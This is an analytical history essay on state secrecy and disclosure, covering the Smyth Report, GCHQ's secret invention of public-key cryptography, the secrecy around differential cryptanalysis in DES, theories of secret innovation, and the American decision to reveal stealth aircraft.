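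The Russian edition contained a sentence from the report's August edition that the Americans had tried to withdraw. It said that an unforeseen poisoning effect had nearly prevented the Hanford reactors from running. Poisoning happens when elements produced by splitting uranium absorb neutrons, which can stop the chain reaction. The sentence did not mention that the element responsible at Hanford was a form of xenon.

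Groves had considered the sentence a borderline case. The written rules should have excluded it, because outsiders did not know about the effect and a college laboratory could not have discovered it without a powerful reactor. Nor could anyone have predicted at the start how bad such effects would be, according to the report. Someone evidently had second thoughts, because the Princeton edition left the sentence out.

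The Soviet translators worked mainly from the Princeton edition but restored the deleted sentence word for word. The American physicist Arnold Kramish noticed this in 1948 and concluded that someone in the Soviet Union had examined the report in great detail. By deleting the sentence, the censors had shown anyone who compared the two editions that it was important. The British government's edition apparently still contained the sentence, so the deletion could not have kept it secret.

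In 1962 Smyth listed the xenon effect among the major secrets that his report did not disclose. The report did not identify xenon or explain how strongly it absorbed neutrons, but a designer who read the August edition would know to expect this kind of problem and could leave room for extra fuel. That warning could have saved the Soviets months, unless their spies had already provided it.

The report also helped Moscow play down its espionage, a use that Groves had presumably not considered. When Canada revealed in 1946 that some of its citizens had given atomic secrets to the Soviet military attaché, the Soviet government answered that the material was poor and already available in the "well-known pamphlets of the American Smyth", as Time's *Espionage Red Faces* reported. That may have been true of the Canadian material, but it was not true of the best Soviet intelligence. Fuchs and Hall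 supplied the plutonium bomb's design, which Smyth had not published. Von Hippel notes that Soviet designers tested the stolen design before their own because they feared execution if the first test failed.

### What was it worth to know which methods worked?

Bertrand Goldschmidt, a French pioneer of nuclear weapons, judged the report's details "invaluable for any country launching into atomic work". He argued that nothing mattered more in a wide field of research than knowing in advance which approaches could succeed, even if one knew only the basic principles.

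A made-up example shows what this knowledge might be worth. Suppose there are n equally promising ways to make bomb material, k of them work, and a country can afford to try only one at a time. On average, it will go through this many failures before its first success:

(n − k) / (k + 1)

If two of five methods work, a country that tries them one at a time in random order will fail once, on average, before it finds one that works. If each failure takes two years, a book that names the two working methods saves that country an average of two years. A country rich enough to try all five at once would save a great deal of money but no time. Knowing which methods work is therefore most valuable to a small program, and Goldschmidt's France was more likely to benefit than the Soviet Union, which already had spies inside the American project.

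Smyth and Groves both thought the greater obstacle was industrial. Groves told a public meeting in December 1945 that the bomb was a problem for Americans' grandchildren. When someone objected that the project's scientists disagreed, he insisted that the difficulties were mainly in engineering. He was mostly right about the difficulties, though badly wrong about how long they would take to overcome. By the autumn of 1945 the Soviet Union knew that the bomb worked, which methods had produced the material and, in great detail, how to design the weapon. It still needed four years to find the uranium, build the plants and train people to run them. Much of the skill involved was tacit, so even a much franker book could not have taught it.

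Smyth pointed out that the Soviet Union had built a hydrogen bomb very quickly, even though the United States had released no official information about the weapon. This fits the view that industry and experience had been the main obstacles to the first Soviet atomic bomb. It doesn't prove that his report was harmless, because by the time they worked on the hydrogen bomb, the Soviets had the factories and experienced staff they had lacked in 1945.

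Nobody can separate the report's effect from that of espionage or of the bombing of Hiroshima, which came within a week of the report's release. Smyth thought nobody could estimate how much either his report or spying had helped other countries, but he suspected that neither had mattered much compared with knowing the basic principles and being certain that a bomb would work. The report probably saved the Soviet Union some months of work and a few mistakes. Even Goldschmidt, who rated its technical value highly, thought the Americans had been wise on balance to publish it, because complete silence would have made the public hungrier for information and led to more leaks.

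## What happens when a secret discovery is made again in the open?

Historians know how long it took outsiders to rediscover public-key cryptography, whereas the censors of the Smyth Report had to guess how quickly fifteen scientists could rediscover the facts they wanted to hide. James Ellis of Britain's GCHQ had the idea by January 1970, and his colleague Clifford Cocks found a practical method in 1973. American academics who knew nothing about this work published the same idea in 1976 and essentially the same method in 1977. GCHQ did not publicly say it had been first until December 1997.

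### The problem of sharing keys

A cipher scrambles a message according to a key, which is a secret number or setting. Until the 1970s the sender and the recipient both needed the same key, so someone had to deliver it safely before they could exchange encrypted messages. If every pair in a group of n people needs its own key, the group needs n(n − 1)/2 keys, or 499,500 for a thousand people.

In the late 1960s, British commanders expected small, cheap radios to soon keep every soldier in touch with his officer. Singh (1999), in *The Alternative History of Public-Key Cryptography*, writes that distributing keys already cost so much that a 10 percent saving would have significantly cut the military's security budget. In 1969 the military asked Ellis to look into the key distribution problem.

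Public-key cryptography makes the delivery unnecessary. The recipient creates two related keys, publishes the one that scrambles messages and keeps the one that unscrambles them. *Unsung Heroes of Cryptography* compares the published key to a supply of open padlocks at the post office. Anyone can lock a box with one, but only the recipient can open it.

### Ellis, Cocks and Williamson

Cryptographers thought two people couldn't communicate secretly without sharing a secret beforehand. It seemed obvious that if the recipient starts out knowing nothing an eavesdropper doesn't, the eavesdropper can read whatever the recipient can. Ellis recalled in *The history of Non-Secret Encryption* that he believed this too until he found a wartime Bell Telephone report about protecting speech on a telephone line. In the method it described, the listener adds noise to the line to drown out the speaker,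 then subtracts it. Only the listener can subtract the noise, because he made it. The two people don't need to share a secret beforehand because the recipient takes part in the scrambling.

Ellis wondered whether ordinary ciphers could work the same way, and one night in bed he proved in a few minutes that they could. His proof uses three enormous tables, which an eavesdropper may also have. The recipient picks a random number k, looks it up in the first table and sends the result, x. The sender looks up x and his message p in the second table and sends back the entry, z. The recipient looks up z and k in the third table and finds p. Someone could always fill in the third table so that this works, and if the first two are large and random enough, an eavesdropper can't work backwards from x and z. Nobody could build tables that big, and Ellis had no practical method to replace them, so in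 his January 1970 report, *The Possibility of Secure Non-Secret Digital Encryption*, he claimed only that a solution existed in theory.

GCHQ's mathematicians spent more than three years looking for a method. Cocks joined the agency in September 1973, and about six weeks later his mentor, Nick Patterson, told him about the problem as a curiosity. Cocks solved it the same day, in half an hour by his own account. In Chalkdust's *In conversation with Clifford Cocks*, he says it helped that he didn't realize how many people had failed and that Patterson had described the problem in mathematical terms. Cocks had also just been studying number theory, Ellis's weak subject.

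His method uses the fact that multiplying two large primes is easy, while recovering them from the product is very hard. Cocks (1973), in *A Note on 'Non-Secret Encryption'*, gives the general rules, which also work with very small numbers:

1. The recipient picks two primes, P = 5 and Q = 7, and sends out only their product, N = 35.
2. The sender raises the message, M = 3, to the power N and keeps the remainder after dividing by N. This is 3^35 mod 35 = 12, so he sends 12.
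3. The recipient calculates 12^5 mod 7 = 3 and 12^3 mod 5 = 3. The only number from 0 to 34 that leaves a remainder of 3 both times is 3, which is the message.

The exponents 5 and 3 follow from Fermat's little theorem. If a prime q does not divide M, then M^(q − 1) leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by q. Modulo 7, M^6 = 1, so multiples of 6 in an exponent make no difference. Since 35 = 5 × 6 + 5, the sender has in effect raised M to the fifth power. Raising the result to the fifth power again gives M^25, which is (M^6)^4 × M, or M. Modulo 5, M^4 = 1 and 35 = 8 × 4 + 3, so the sender has cubed M. Cubing again gives M^9, which is (M^4)^2 × M, or M.

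Some pairs of primes won't work. With 3 and 7, for example, the recipient would have to recover a number from its cube modulo 7, which is the same for 1, 2 and 4. Cocks therefore required that neither prime divide one less than the other.

An eavesdropper who could factor N into its primes could also find the exponents. Small numbers such as 35 are easy to factor, but Cocks estimated that an eavesdropper's work would grow roughly as N^(1/4), while the users' work would grow only as the square or cube of log N. For a 100-digit number, the eavesdropper would need about 10^25 steps and the users tens of millions. Mathematicians have since found faster ways to factor, and users now commonly choose numbers with more than 600 digits.

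Cocks explained his scheme to Malcolm Williamson, an old school friend who had recently joined GCHQ. Williamson thought it must be wrong and spent five hours at home looking for the flaw, but came up with another scheme instead. *Non-Secret Encryption Using a Finite Field* (Williamson, 1974) describes a method that needs three transmissions for every message. Ellis says that Williamson later found a simpler method, the key exchange that Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman went on to publish. Singh, however, suggests that this key exchange was the scheme Williamson came up with at home.

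In the simple version, two people agree openly on two numbers, say 3 and 17. One secretly picks 3 and sends 3^3 mod 17 = 10. The other secretly picks 5 and sends 3^5 mod 17 = 5. The first then calculates 5^3 mod 17 and the second 10^5 mod 17, and both get 6, which they can use as a key. An eavesdropper sees the 10 and the 5 but not the secret powers. When the numbers are very large, nobody knows a quick way to work out those powers on an ordinary computer.

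### The same discoveries in the open

Hellman was at Stanford University when he took up cryptography, and he recalled in *An Overview of Public Key Cryptography* (2002) that most of his colleagues thought he was crazy to do so. The National Security Agency (NSA), GCHQ's American counterpart, had been spending heavily on the field for decades, and his colleagues warned him that the government would classify anything good he found.

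Ralph Merkle, a student at Berkeley, found a partial solution in 1974. One person sends another a million puzzles, each hiding a different key and a serial number. The second person solves one at random and announces its serial number, so both know which key to use. An eavesdropper would have to solve half a million puzzles, on average, to find the key. That would slow an eavesdropper down, but not enough to keep out a rich government.

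In June 1976 Diffie and Hellman presented the idea of public keys at a computer conference, but without a practical method. According to Bomgardner's *Non-Secret Encryption*, an NSA history, Ellis judged in a classified paper that July that the two had little idea how to find one. Diffie and Hellman found the key exchange a month later. In April 1977 Ron Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman of MIT described the factoring-based encryption method now called RSA. In RSA, the recipient can choose the power to which the sender raises the message, and Cocks's scheme is the special case where that power is N. Ellis acknowledged that RSA was more convenient, because a small power makes scrambling much quicker.

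| Discovery | Inside GCHQ | In the open |
|---|---|---|
| Public keys are possible | Ellis, January 1970 | Diffie and Hellman, June 1976 |
| Factoring method | Cocks, November 1973 | Rivest, Shamir and Adleman, April 1977 |
| Simple key exchange | Williamson, written up August 1976 | Diffie and Hellman, published November 1976 |

The academics went from the general idea to the factoring method in ten months, while GCHQ took nearly four years. The comparison isn't fair, because the MIT group could learn from Diffie and Hellman's key exchange and much better computers were on the way. But once Diffie and Hellman had published the problem, any mathematician could try it. GCHQ could show it only to its own staff and allies, and had to wait for the right recruit.

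GCHQ's claim to have been first rests mostly on documents it released itself, and it did not publish Ellis's 1970 report until 2016, according to The Aperiodical's *GCHQ has declassified James Ellis's papers on public key cryptography*. Ross Anderson, a British security researcher, questioned the claim when it first appeared. The best outside support is an NSA memo of October 1976, which mentions Williamson's 1974 paper and was written when GCHQ had no public credit to gain. Diffie accepted that GCHQ had made a parallel discovery, according to Times Higher Education's *Going to war over prime numbers*. The academics are also unlikely to have had inside help, because they found the two methods in the opposite order from GCHQ, and Bomgardner treats the match as a coincidence.

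Stricter security at GCHQ would have made no difference, since the academics wanted to solve the same problem and the mathematics they needed was already in print. How long such a secret lasts depends heavily on how many outsiders are working on the problem. If each would make the discovery once in fifty years on average, five people working separately would need about ten years and fifty people about one. The holder of the secret usually doesn't know how many outsiders there are and can misjudge even the ones he knows about, as Ellis's paper of July 1976 shows.

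### What did GCHQ gain by keeping quiet?

GCHQ considered building Cocks's system but decided it was too expensive. Cocks told Chalkdust that it would have needed special hardware and still been very slow, when the original aim had been to save money. Williamson (1976), in *Thoughts on Cheaper Non-Secret Encryption*, estimated that a minicomputer would take about five minutes to produce 1,600 bits of key. By then he doubted the whole theory because he could not prove it was secure.

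Five minutes is tolerable if people use the result only as the key for a faster, conventional cipher. DES, the American standard cipher of the time, needed a key of only 56 bits. Schneier (1998) argues in *The Secret Story of Nonsecret Encryption* that GCHQ missed both this use and digital signatures, which let anyone check who wrote a message. He seems to be wrong about the keys, because Ellis describes the number produced by Williamson's exchange as a key to be used in the normal way. Missing signatures was a serious omission. Diffie and Hellman introduced them in their 1976 paper, and most internet security now uses them.

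The NSA knew about GCHQ's work by October 1976, but it did not rush to use it either. *A History of U.S. Communications Security* (Boak, 1981), a set of secret lectures for NSA staff, listed the drawbacks of public-key cryptography (PKC). Keys had to be about 1,000 bits long, a single transmission error made the whole message unreadable, and an impostor could send out his own key under someone else's name. Boak thought the method might be useful for sending new conventional keys to small groups, but was "not yet prepared to accept PKC as a wave of the future". The first military device known to use it was the STU-III secure telephone of the mid-1980s, according to the newsletter Crypto-Gram (1998).

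Meanwhile, the academics and the companies that took up their work turned it into products. In 1996 RSA Data Security, the firm that sold RSA, was bought for $200 million. Web browsers came to rely on these methods to protect shopping and banking. Williamson had wanted GCHQ to go public in 1976 to block Diffie and Hellman's patent application, but his managers refused. Singh writes that by the early 1980s they were starting to regret that decision.

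GCHQ seems to have gained very little from keeping its discovery secret. Before 1976 its silence may have kept the idea from the Soviet Union, but Soviet computers could hardly have been better suited to it than British ones. After 1977 any government could read the method in print. In 1979 Robert Kibler, an NSA mathematician, worried that public-key methods would improve commercial cipher machines and educate the rest of the world. That was a sensible worry for an eavesdropping agency, but GCHQ could no longer prevent this by hiding its own role.

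The British work stayed secret even after the open rediscovery. In September 1982 Diffie, who had heard a rumor about it, visited Ellis in Cheltenham and took him to a pub. According to Singh, Diffie asked how Ellis had invented public-key cryptography, and Ellis whispered that "you people did much more with it than we did". Bomgardner quotes Ellis's classified memo about the meeting, in which Ellis gave his answer as "that is what you did. Who said I did?" Ellis also wrote that three pints of strong cider had left Diffie befuddled. Neither account is very reliable, because Ellis had a good reason to tell his employers that he had given nothing away, and Singh was writing many years later.

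GCHQ considered announcing the discovery in 1984, partly to impress customers outside the military, but dropped the idea while the government was embarrassed by *Spycatcher*, a retired intelligence officer's memoir. In 1997 Cocks was preparing to give a public talk on RSA to cryptographers, some of whom had heard the rumors. Under the existing policy he would have had to lie if anyone asked whether he had invented it, so GCHQ allowed him to begin with the history of the discovery. Ellis died on 25 November, and Cocks gave the talk on 18 December. *secret history of the development of PK crypto*, an email by Blaze (1997), shows that Ellis's own account was on the web at least two days before the talk.

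### Why differential cryptanalysis stayed secret longer

IBM designed DES in the early 1970s, with advice from the NSA. In 1974 its designers found a new way to attack ciphers, later called differential cryptanalysis, which the NSA also knew about. The attacker studies pairs of messages that differ in a chosen way. DES mixes in its key by a kind of addition, which leaves such a difference unchanged. For example, adding a secret 12 to both 5 and 9 gives 17 and 21, which are still 4 apart. The attacker can follow the difference through these steps without knowing the key. Only the cipher's substitution tables make the difference hard to predict, and if a table turns one difference into another too often, the attacker can use that pattern to work out part of the key.

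IBM chose the DES tables to suppress these patterns. It published the tables but, after talking to the NSA, kept the reasons for them secret. Academics could see that the tables weren't random, and some suspected that the NSA had planted a weakness. In 1990 Eli Biham and Shamir, one of the inventors of RSA, published the attack, which they had discovered independently. DES resisted it surprisingly well, but some other ciphers, such as the Japanese FEAL, did not. Don Coppersmith, who had worked on DES at IBM, confirmed in 1994 that the team had known about the attack twenty years earlier. He said that publishing the design rules would have revealed it and weakened the American lead over other countries.

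This secret lasted about sixteen years, compared with about three and a half for Cocks's method. One reason is that IBM and the NSA could use it without telling anyone. People who bought DES equipment were protected without needing to know why the tables worked, and the NSA could try the attack on foreign ciphers from a distance. Public-key cryptography needs new equipment at both ends. It is most useful to strangers who have never exchanged keys, such as a shop and its customers, and GCHQ could not have given it to them in secret.

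Differential cryptanalysis loses value once it becomes public, because designers who know of the attack can strengthen their ciphers against it, whereas key exchange works just as well when everybody understands it.

Fewer people were probably also looking for the attack. Anyone who wanted to protect a computer network in the 1970s ran into the problem of distributing keys, but academics had hardly any modern ciphers to practice on until the government published DES. Their skill grew after that, and by March 1994 the NSA's in-house magazine, Cryptolog (1994), described the "ever-increasing mathematical sophistication" of cryptographers outside the agency.

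How much the NSA gained is hard to say, because it has not revealed which foreign ciphers it broke this way. Against that, the agency put up with years of suspicion over tables that were actually good. (Critics who complained that the 56-bit key was too short had a much better case.)

### Does secrecy make an organization less inventive?

Arthur Kantrowitz, an American physicist, argued in his 1989 essay *The Weapon of Openness* that secrecy eventually weakens the side that practices it. Without outside criticism, whoever has more political power tends to win disputes inside a secret project, so errors survive if important people have staked their reputations on them. Secrecy also hides waste and corruption, which Kantrowitz thought got worse with time. He believed secrecy could work well for a few years in an emergency, while an open society's scientists still had their good habits, which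 would explain the success of the Manhattan Project.

Kantrowitz used cryptography as an example. Bobby Inman, a former NSA director, had warned that a handful of mathematicians doing open research might reveal to other countries that their codes were insecure. Kantrowitz took this to mean that the best secret programs abroad would miss what a small open program could find, and he asked why the same should not be true of the NSA.

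The two cases are evidence against Kantrowitz's view of discovery. GCHQ found public-key cryptography first, and the NSA, more than twenty years old in 1974, was still far ahead on differential cryptanalysis. His view of what happens after a discovery holds up better. When Williamson became unsure of his method, he could ask only his colleagues to look for a flaw, and he admitted that he lacked the background to follow the published work on the complexity of such calculations. An academic could have asked the people who wrote it. Chalkdust reports that Cocks learned of RSA while reading *Scientific American* over lunch. He later became GCHQ's chief mathematician and, in that role, set up an institute in Bristol where academics spend half their time on the agency's problems, because GCHQ needed their fresh ideas.

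Kantrowitz's essay gives little evidence for steady decay, though economists have since measured how secrecy affects later invention in industry.

*Secret Innovation* (Joseph and Poznansky, 2024) argues that secret organizations can pursue risky ideas that open ones would reject. The paper is mainly about secrecy inside an agency, where researchers hide early work from their own managers. In its model, testing an idea does political damage, such as a scandal over the experiments, and deploying it does further damage. Whichever of the two, researcher or manager, authorizes a step bears the full damage from it, while the other bears only a fraction. In an open agency the manager has to authorize both steps, but in a secret one the researcher can authorize the test herself and go to the manager only if it succeeds.

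Suppose a test has a 10 percent chance of success, and a successful project is worth 100 to each of them. The test costs 7, deployment costs 40, and the person who did not authorize a step bears a quarter of its cost.

- A manager who authorizes the test expects 0.1 × (100 − 40) − 7 = −1, so he refuses.
- A researcher who runs it secretly expects 0.1 × (100 − 10) − 7 = 2, so she goes ahead.
- A manager who doesn't ask what she is doing expects 0.1 × (100 − 40) − 1.75 = 4.25.

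The two people have the same goals and face the same costs, yet the manager is better off not knowing and would choose not to check on her even if he could do so for free. The model also predicts that secret agencies will abandon more of their ideas after testing, but that the ideas they keep will tend to be more radical.

Joseph and Poznansky illustrate this with two CIA programs. The first, MKULTRA, was a search for mind control, which American officials feared the Soviet Union and China had already mastered. In April 1953 the agency's director, Allen Dulles, let the researcher Sidney Gottlieb run experiments with almost no oversight. Gottlieb tested LSD on people who had not volunteered and did not know they were taking it. Dulles and other managers had approved research with such drugs but did not know the details. The program's exposure in the 1970s led to reforms of the intelligence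 agencies.

The other program was CORONA, the first reconnaissance satellite. Many people doubted that a satellite could work, and researchers knew so little about the upper atmosphere that they could hardly estimate the odds. Donald Quarles, the secretary of the air force, knew that Congress was watching him and would blame him for wasted money. He also risked appearing to undermine President Eisenhower's policy of keeping space peaceful. Two air force officers, Bernard Schriever and Frederic Oder, wanted to pursue the idea, and the CIA could pay for it without the usual scrutiny. The satellite worked and photographed the Soviet Union for years.

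Two cases picked to illustrate a theory can't show that secret agencies are more inventive on average. The model also leaves out much of the harm, since Gottlieb's treatment of his subjects counts only to the extent that officials felt guilty or feared exposure. An open agency would probably have stopped MKULTRA at the start, which would have been the right decision.

Ellis did not need this kind of protection. His proof cost almost nothing and harmed nobody, and he took it straight to his managers, who had experts check it. GCHQ helped him by tolerating his eccentricity and his questioning of what everyone else took for granted, but a university could have done that just as well. Joseph and Poznansky accept that even secretive agencies may share a project more widely after the first tests to improve it. GCHQ shared Cocks's method with allied agencies, but they were not the ones who would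 find a use for it.

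## When does it pay to reveal a secret weapon?

GCHQ could have won credit by announcing public-key cryptography in 1973, but the news would not have frightened anyone. A government that hides a weapon, by contrast, gives up the chance to deter a rival with it. Green and Long's theory starts from the trade-off that a clandestine capability brings political influence only if the rival knows of it, but that knowledge would stop the capability from working in battle.

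On the International Security podcast, Long said that academics had mostly assumed states would always keep such capabilities hidden. He and Green think states sometimes benefit from revealing one, even at the risk of losing it.

### Two conditions for revealing a capability

The first condition is that the holder can do without the capability. According to the journal's summary of Green and Long's article, states are more likely to reveal a capability that can "potentially be duplicated", meaning that the holder has other ways to do the same job, not that a rival could copy it. Green and Long's 2017 article called this consideration "military uniqueness". For example, a navy with three ways to find enemy submarines can still find them if it loses one.

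The second condition is that the rival will be slow to respond. A programmer can repair a software flaw with a few lines of code, but a navy needs years to replace noisy submarines.

A simple formula combines the two. Suppose a capability is worth V a year and will stay useful for L more years if it remains secret. If the holder reveals it, the rival removes the weakness after T years, and the holder's other capabilities then make up a share b of the loss. Revealing it costs

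(1 − b) × (L − T) × V

and pays if the political gain is larger. With invented figures and L set at ten years, the cost in years of lost value is:

| | Rival needs 1 year to respond | Rival needs 8 years |
|---|---|---|
| Holder has no substitute | 9 | 2 |
| Substitutes cover 80 percent | 1.8 | 0.4 |

In this example, either condition alone removes most of what the holder would lose by revealing the capability, so the holder might reveal even a unique one if the political gain was large and the rival was slow enough.

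Green and Long give a Cold War example from each extreme. East German intelligence sources described CANOPY WING, an American program of the early 1980s for interfering with the radio links that controlled Soviet forces, including nuclear ones. If the reports are right, the capability was unique but the Soviets could have defeated it fairly easily, and the United States kept quiet about it. In 1983, after a Soviet fighter shot down a Korean airliner, the Reagan administration released intercepted Soviet air defense messages to show that Moscow was lying about what had happened. The United States had plenty of other ways to eavesdrop. Changing the communications system would have been expensive for the Soviets, and their air defense forces were powerful enough to resist an overhaul.

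The value of revealing a weapon also depends on timing. In a major war, Long expects states to use what they have, though the Allies' delay in making full use of the proximity fuze shows that they may not. In a crisis, a rival who learns of a capability can back down, fix the weakness and return two years later with the same demands. Long therefore thinks revealing a capability is most useful in peacetime, when it can influence what a rival builds over many years.

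### When the navy began to talk about submarines

The main case in Green and Long's article is the American tracking of Soviet missile submarines. In the 1960s, the United States had two reasons to keep the tracking secret. It gave warning of a Soviet attack, which the United States could hardly get any other way, and American officials expected the Soviets to make their submarines harder to find once they understood that the submarines could be tracked.

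After the Walker spy ring exposed American tracking of Soviet submarines, the Soviets developed longer-range missiles and kept the submarines that carried them close to home to protect them. The United States had to work hard to regain some of its ability to find them, and had succeeded by the 1980s. American admirals then discussed the subject much more openly, including in testimony to Congress. They had become confident that the Soviets would struggle to build quiet submarines even if they knew they needed them. A former policymaker told researchers that the aim was to show Moscow that the "mountain" of American military and industrial strength was too high to climb.

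The change was probably less sharp than this account suggests. CNA's *U.S. Declaratory Policy on Soviet SSBN Security, 1970 to 1985* (1986) concluded that official statements since 1970 would have led any reasonable analyst to infer that Soviet missile submarines were targets. But the United States had kept secret how well it could find them.

Americans may also have been too confident about Soviet engineering. The Los Angeles Times (1985) reported that American submarines often trailed Soviet ones from within 200 yards, but also that the Soviets had been concentrating on quieter boats for about ten years. Long judged the openness of the 1980s "fairly effective". The policymaker's remark about the mountain is good evidence of what the Americans intended, but not of how Moscow reacted.

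A rival who cannot counter a weapon may still copy it, and so may other countries. Allison and Herzog (2020), in *Correspondence*, warned of such technological diffusion in an exchange with Green and Long. This is a serious problem for Green and Long's theory, whose second condition covers only one adversary's countermeasures. For example, the Soviet Tu-160 bomber somewhat resembled the American B-1, which the United States had developed openly and which influenced the Soviet design. The theory could add copying as a third consideration, since Long has said that he and Green never meant their two conditions to be a complete list. The danger also depends on what the holder reveals. As Brodie pointed out, news that a weapon exists is much less useful to a copier than blueprints.

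### How stealth aircraft avoid radar

A radar sends out radio waves and detects the echo from an aircraft. The waves spread out on the way there, and the echo spreads out on the way back, so the strength of the returning signal falls with the fourth power of the distance. The range R at which a radar can detect an aircraft is therefore proportional to the fourth root of the aircraft's radar cross-section σ, a measure of how strong an echo it returns:

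R ∝ σ^(1/4)

Cutting the radar echo by 90 percent reduces the detection range by less than half. To shorten that range from 200 miles to 20, designers must cut the echo to one ten-thousandth of its original strength.

Most of the reduction comes from the aircraft's shape. An ordinary aircraft has many surfaces and corners that send radio waves straight back to the radar. Lockheed built the first stealth fighter from flat panels tilted to reflect most of the waves in other directions. Coatings absorbed some of the remaining energy and turned it into heat. The edges of the panels were a harder problem because an edge scatters waves in many directions. These echoes are weak, but they matter once the panels reflect very little toward the radar.

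Pyotr Ufimtsev, a physicist in Moscow, had found a better way to calculate radar reflections. The usual method treated each point on a panel as if it were part of an endless flat sheet, which is reasonable in the middle but wrong near the edge. Ufimtsev corrected for the extra electric currents there. He published the theory in 1962 as *Method of Edge Waves in the Physical Theory of Diffraction*, and the US Air Force translated it in 1971. Soviet officials had apparently seen no military use for it.

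Denys Overholser, a radar specialist at Lockheed, recognized that Ufimtsev's theory could help a computer predict the radar echo from a whole aircraft. Engineers could then compare shapes without building a model of each one. Ben Rich, who ran Lockheed's secret design shop, gave Ufimtsev much of the credit for the breakthrough, though he was writing nearly twenty years later. Ufimtsev's book contained equations rather than an aircraft design, but it seems to have saved Rich's engineers a good deal of work.

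Soviet designers could have read the same book thirteen years before Lockheed began its design. In a 1984 report quoted by Mahnken, the CIA was certain that the Soviet Union had no stealth program in the 1970s. The Americans had a stronger reason to want one, since ground defenses had shot down many attacking aircraft in Vietnam and the 1973 Arab-Israeli war, and they had to plan for attacks through the dense air defenses of the Soviet Union and its allies.

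### What the United States revealed about stealth, and when

American stealth research began fairly openly. In June 1975 the magazine *Aviation Week* reported that the Pentagon's research agency, now called DARPA, was paying three companies to study an aircraft that could evade radar. Lockheed and Northrop won contracts that November to build full-size models for radar tests, at about $1.5 million each. In April 1976 Lockheed got permission to build two small test aircraft under the code name HAVE BLUE. In flights against various radars, including real Soviet equipment, they were virtually undetectable. By then the program was highly classified, though the press still reported the contract and the first flights in little detail.

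In November 1978 the Air Force began the program that produced the F-117 stealth attack aircraft. Harold Brown, President Carter's defense secretary, made stealth technology public on 22 August 1980. He said it "alters the military balance significantly", but did not reveal that Lockheed was already building an operational aircraft. The announcement shocked the people running the program.

Carter was running for re-election, and Republicans had attacked him for canceling the B-1 bomber in 1977. They accused him of revealing a military secret to win votes. The charge was partly fair. Mahnken finds that the administration did want to answer the criticism over the B-1. But the F-117 was also only about two years from deployment, and its budget would soon have been hard to hide. Reagan's officials evidently took the charge seriously, because they delayed their own announcement of the F-117 until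 after the 1988 election.

The F-117 first flew in 1981 and became operational in October 1983 at a new $200 million base in the Nevada desert. People outside the program knew that something was there but not what it looked like. In 1986 a toy company sold a model of an "F-19 Stealth Fighter" that looked little like the real aircraft. The Pentagon unveiled the F-117 on 10 November 1988, and twelve days later it displayed the B-2, a larger stealth bomber built by Northrop.

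Secrecy added perhaps 10 to 15 percent to the cost of the B-2. The Air Force officially ranked security first among the program's priorities, ahead of performance, schedule and cost. Some members of Congress suspected that the Pentagon was using classification to avoid scrutiny, and in June 1986 the Air Force released the program's overall cost. In 1981 the FBI discovered that, despite the security, an engineer at Hughes, another contractor, had sold the Soviets information about the bomber's radar.

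The F-117 saw limited use in Panama in 1989. In the 1991 Gulf War it was central to the air campaign against Iraq, and its ability to hit defended targets with guided bombs finally showed how well stealth worked in combat.

On the fourth night of NATO's air war against Serbia in 1999, Serbian gunners shot down an F-117 with old Soviet SA-3 missiles. Mahnken attributes the loss to luck, the Serbs' simple tactics and adaptation to American methods, and poor planning by overconfident American forces. Serbia put parts of the wreck in a museum and reportedly gave others to Russia, whose scientists are said to have used them to improve air defenses. The worst known exposure of the F-117's technology therefore came from its use in combat, more than ten years after the Pentagon unveiled the plane.

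### Why stealth was a good secret to reveal

Stealth is only partly a clandestine capability in Green and Long's sense. Air defense crews who know an F-117 is coming will still have trouble finding it, but knowing the details of its shape and coatings would help them. Holmes argues that a government can reveal what a weapon can do while hiding the technical data. Brown's announcement did roughly that, and the Pentagon protected the details for years afterwards.

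Both of Green and Long's conditions favored revealing the technology. The United States had other ways to attack through Soviet air defenses, such as cruise missiles and bombers that flew too low for most radars. The Soviets were also likely to respond slowly. A 1985 US intelligence estimate concluded that their defenses would remain vulnerable to stealth aircraft for at least ten years. The Soviets had invested heavily in existing radars, lacked advanced facilities for measuring radar echoes, and took a long time to develop new equipment.

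American officials knew more about the Soviet Union's ability to respond than the holder of a secret usually would. Adolf Tolkachev, an engineer at a Soviet radar design bureau, spied for the United States from 1977 to 1985 and could tell them what future Soviet radars would be able to do. Without such a source, a government could easily mistake a rival's silence for an inability to respond.

The United States may also have lied about how stealth worked. French intelligence had obtained the Farewell Dossier, documents showing which Western technologies the KGB was trying to steal. The CIA based a deception campaign on the dossier, and one of the campaign's chief architects later claimed, citing unclassified sources, that the Pentagon had introduced misleading information about stealth aircraft. Green and Long think this let Moscow see that stealth was real without learning enough to defeat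 it. In 1988 the CIA found no evidence of a Soviet system designed to counter stealth. A successful deception would explain this, but Soviet engineers might have failed just as badly with accurate information, given the weaknesses that the 1985 estimate described.

### Did stealth make the Soviet Union spend more?

Mahnken describes the unveiling of the F-117 and B-2 as part of a long American effort to impose costs on the Soviet Union. Under this strategy, which he calls selective disclosure, a government reveals a capability partly to provoke an expensive response. The government should choose a capability that worries its rival and takes a lot of time and money to counter, and should have its own next step ready.

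The Soviet Union was a promising target. Until the early 1960s it had spent more on air defense than on nuclear weapons, and even after long-range missiles arrived, air defense took about 15 percent of its military budget. In 1987 Caspar Weinberger, Reagan's defense secretary, said that American bombers had already forced the Soviets to invest the equivalent of more than $120 billion in air defense.

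But Weinberger was writing to Congress, which he needed to fund more bombers, and his figure covered the response to bombers in general. For stealth in particular, Mahnken's main evidence is that the Soviets increased their air defense budget by 8 percent a year after the F-117 was deployed. At that rate, the budget would have grown by almost half in five years. Mahnken takes the 8 percent figure from a history of stealth by Peter Westwick and cites no Soviet budget records for it.

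Even if the figure is right, the timing does not support the claim that unveiling the two aircraft caused the increase. The F-117 became operational in 1983, and the Pentagon did not acknowledge it until 1988, only three years before the Soviet Union collapsed. The earlier increase could have been a response to Brown's announcement, the press reports or what Soviet spies had learned, or to cruise missiles and the B-1, which Reagan had revived. To separate these causes, historians would need Soviet records of why officials approved particular radars and missiles. Stealth may well have added to Soviet costs, but the available evidence cannot show that this was because of when the Americans chose to reveal it.

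The MiG-25 interceptor and the SA-5 missile are a clearer case of wasted Soviet money. The Soviets launched both expensive programs in response to American projects for fast, high-flying aircraft. The United States never deployed most of those aircraft, and the Soviets then faced bombers that flew low. But this was hardly a deliberate ploy, because the United States had meant to deploy the aircraft when it started the projects.

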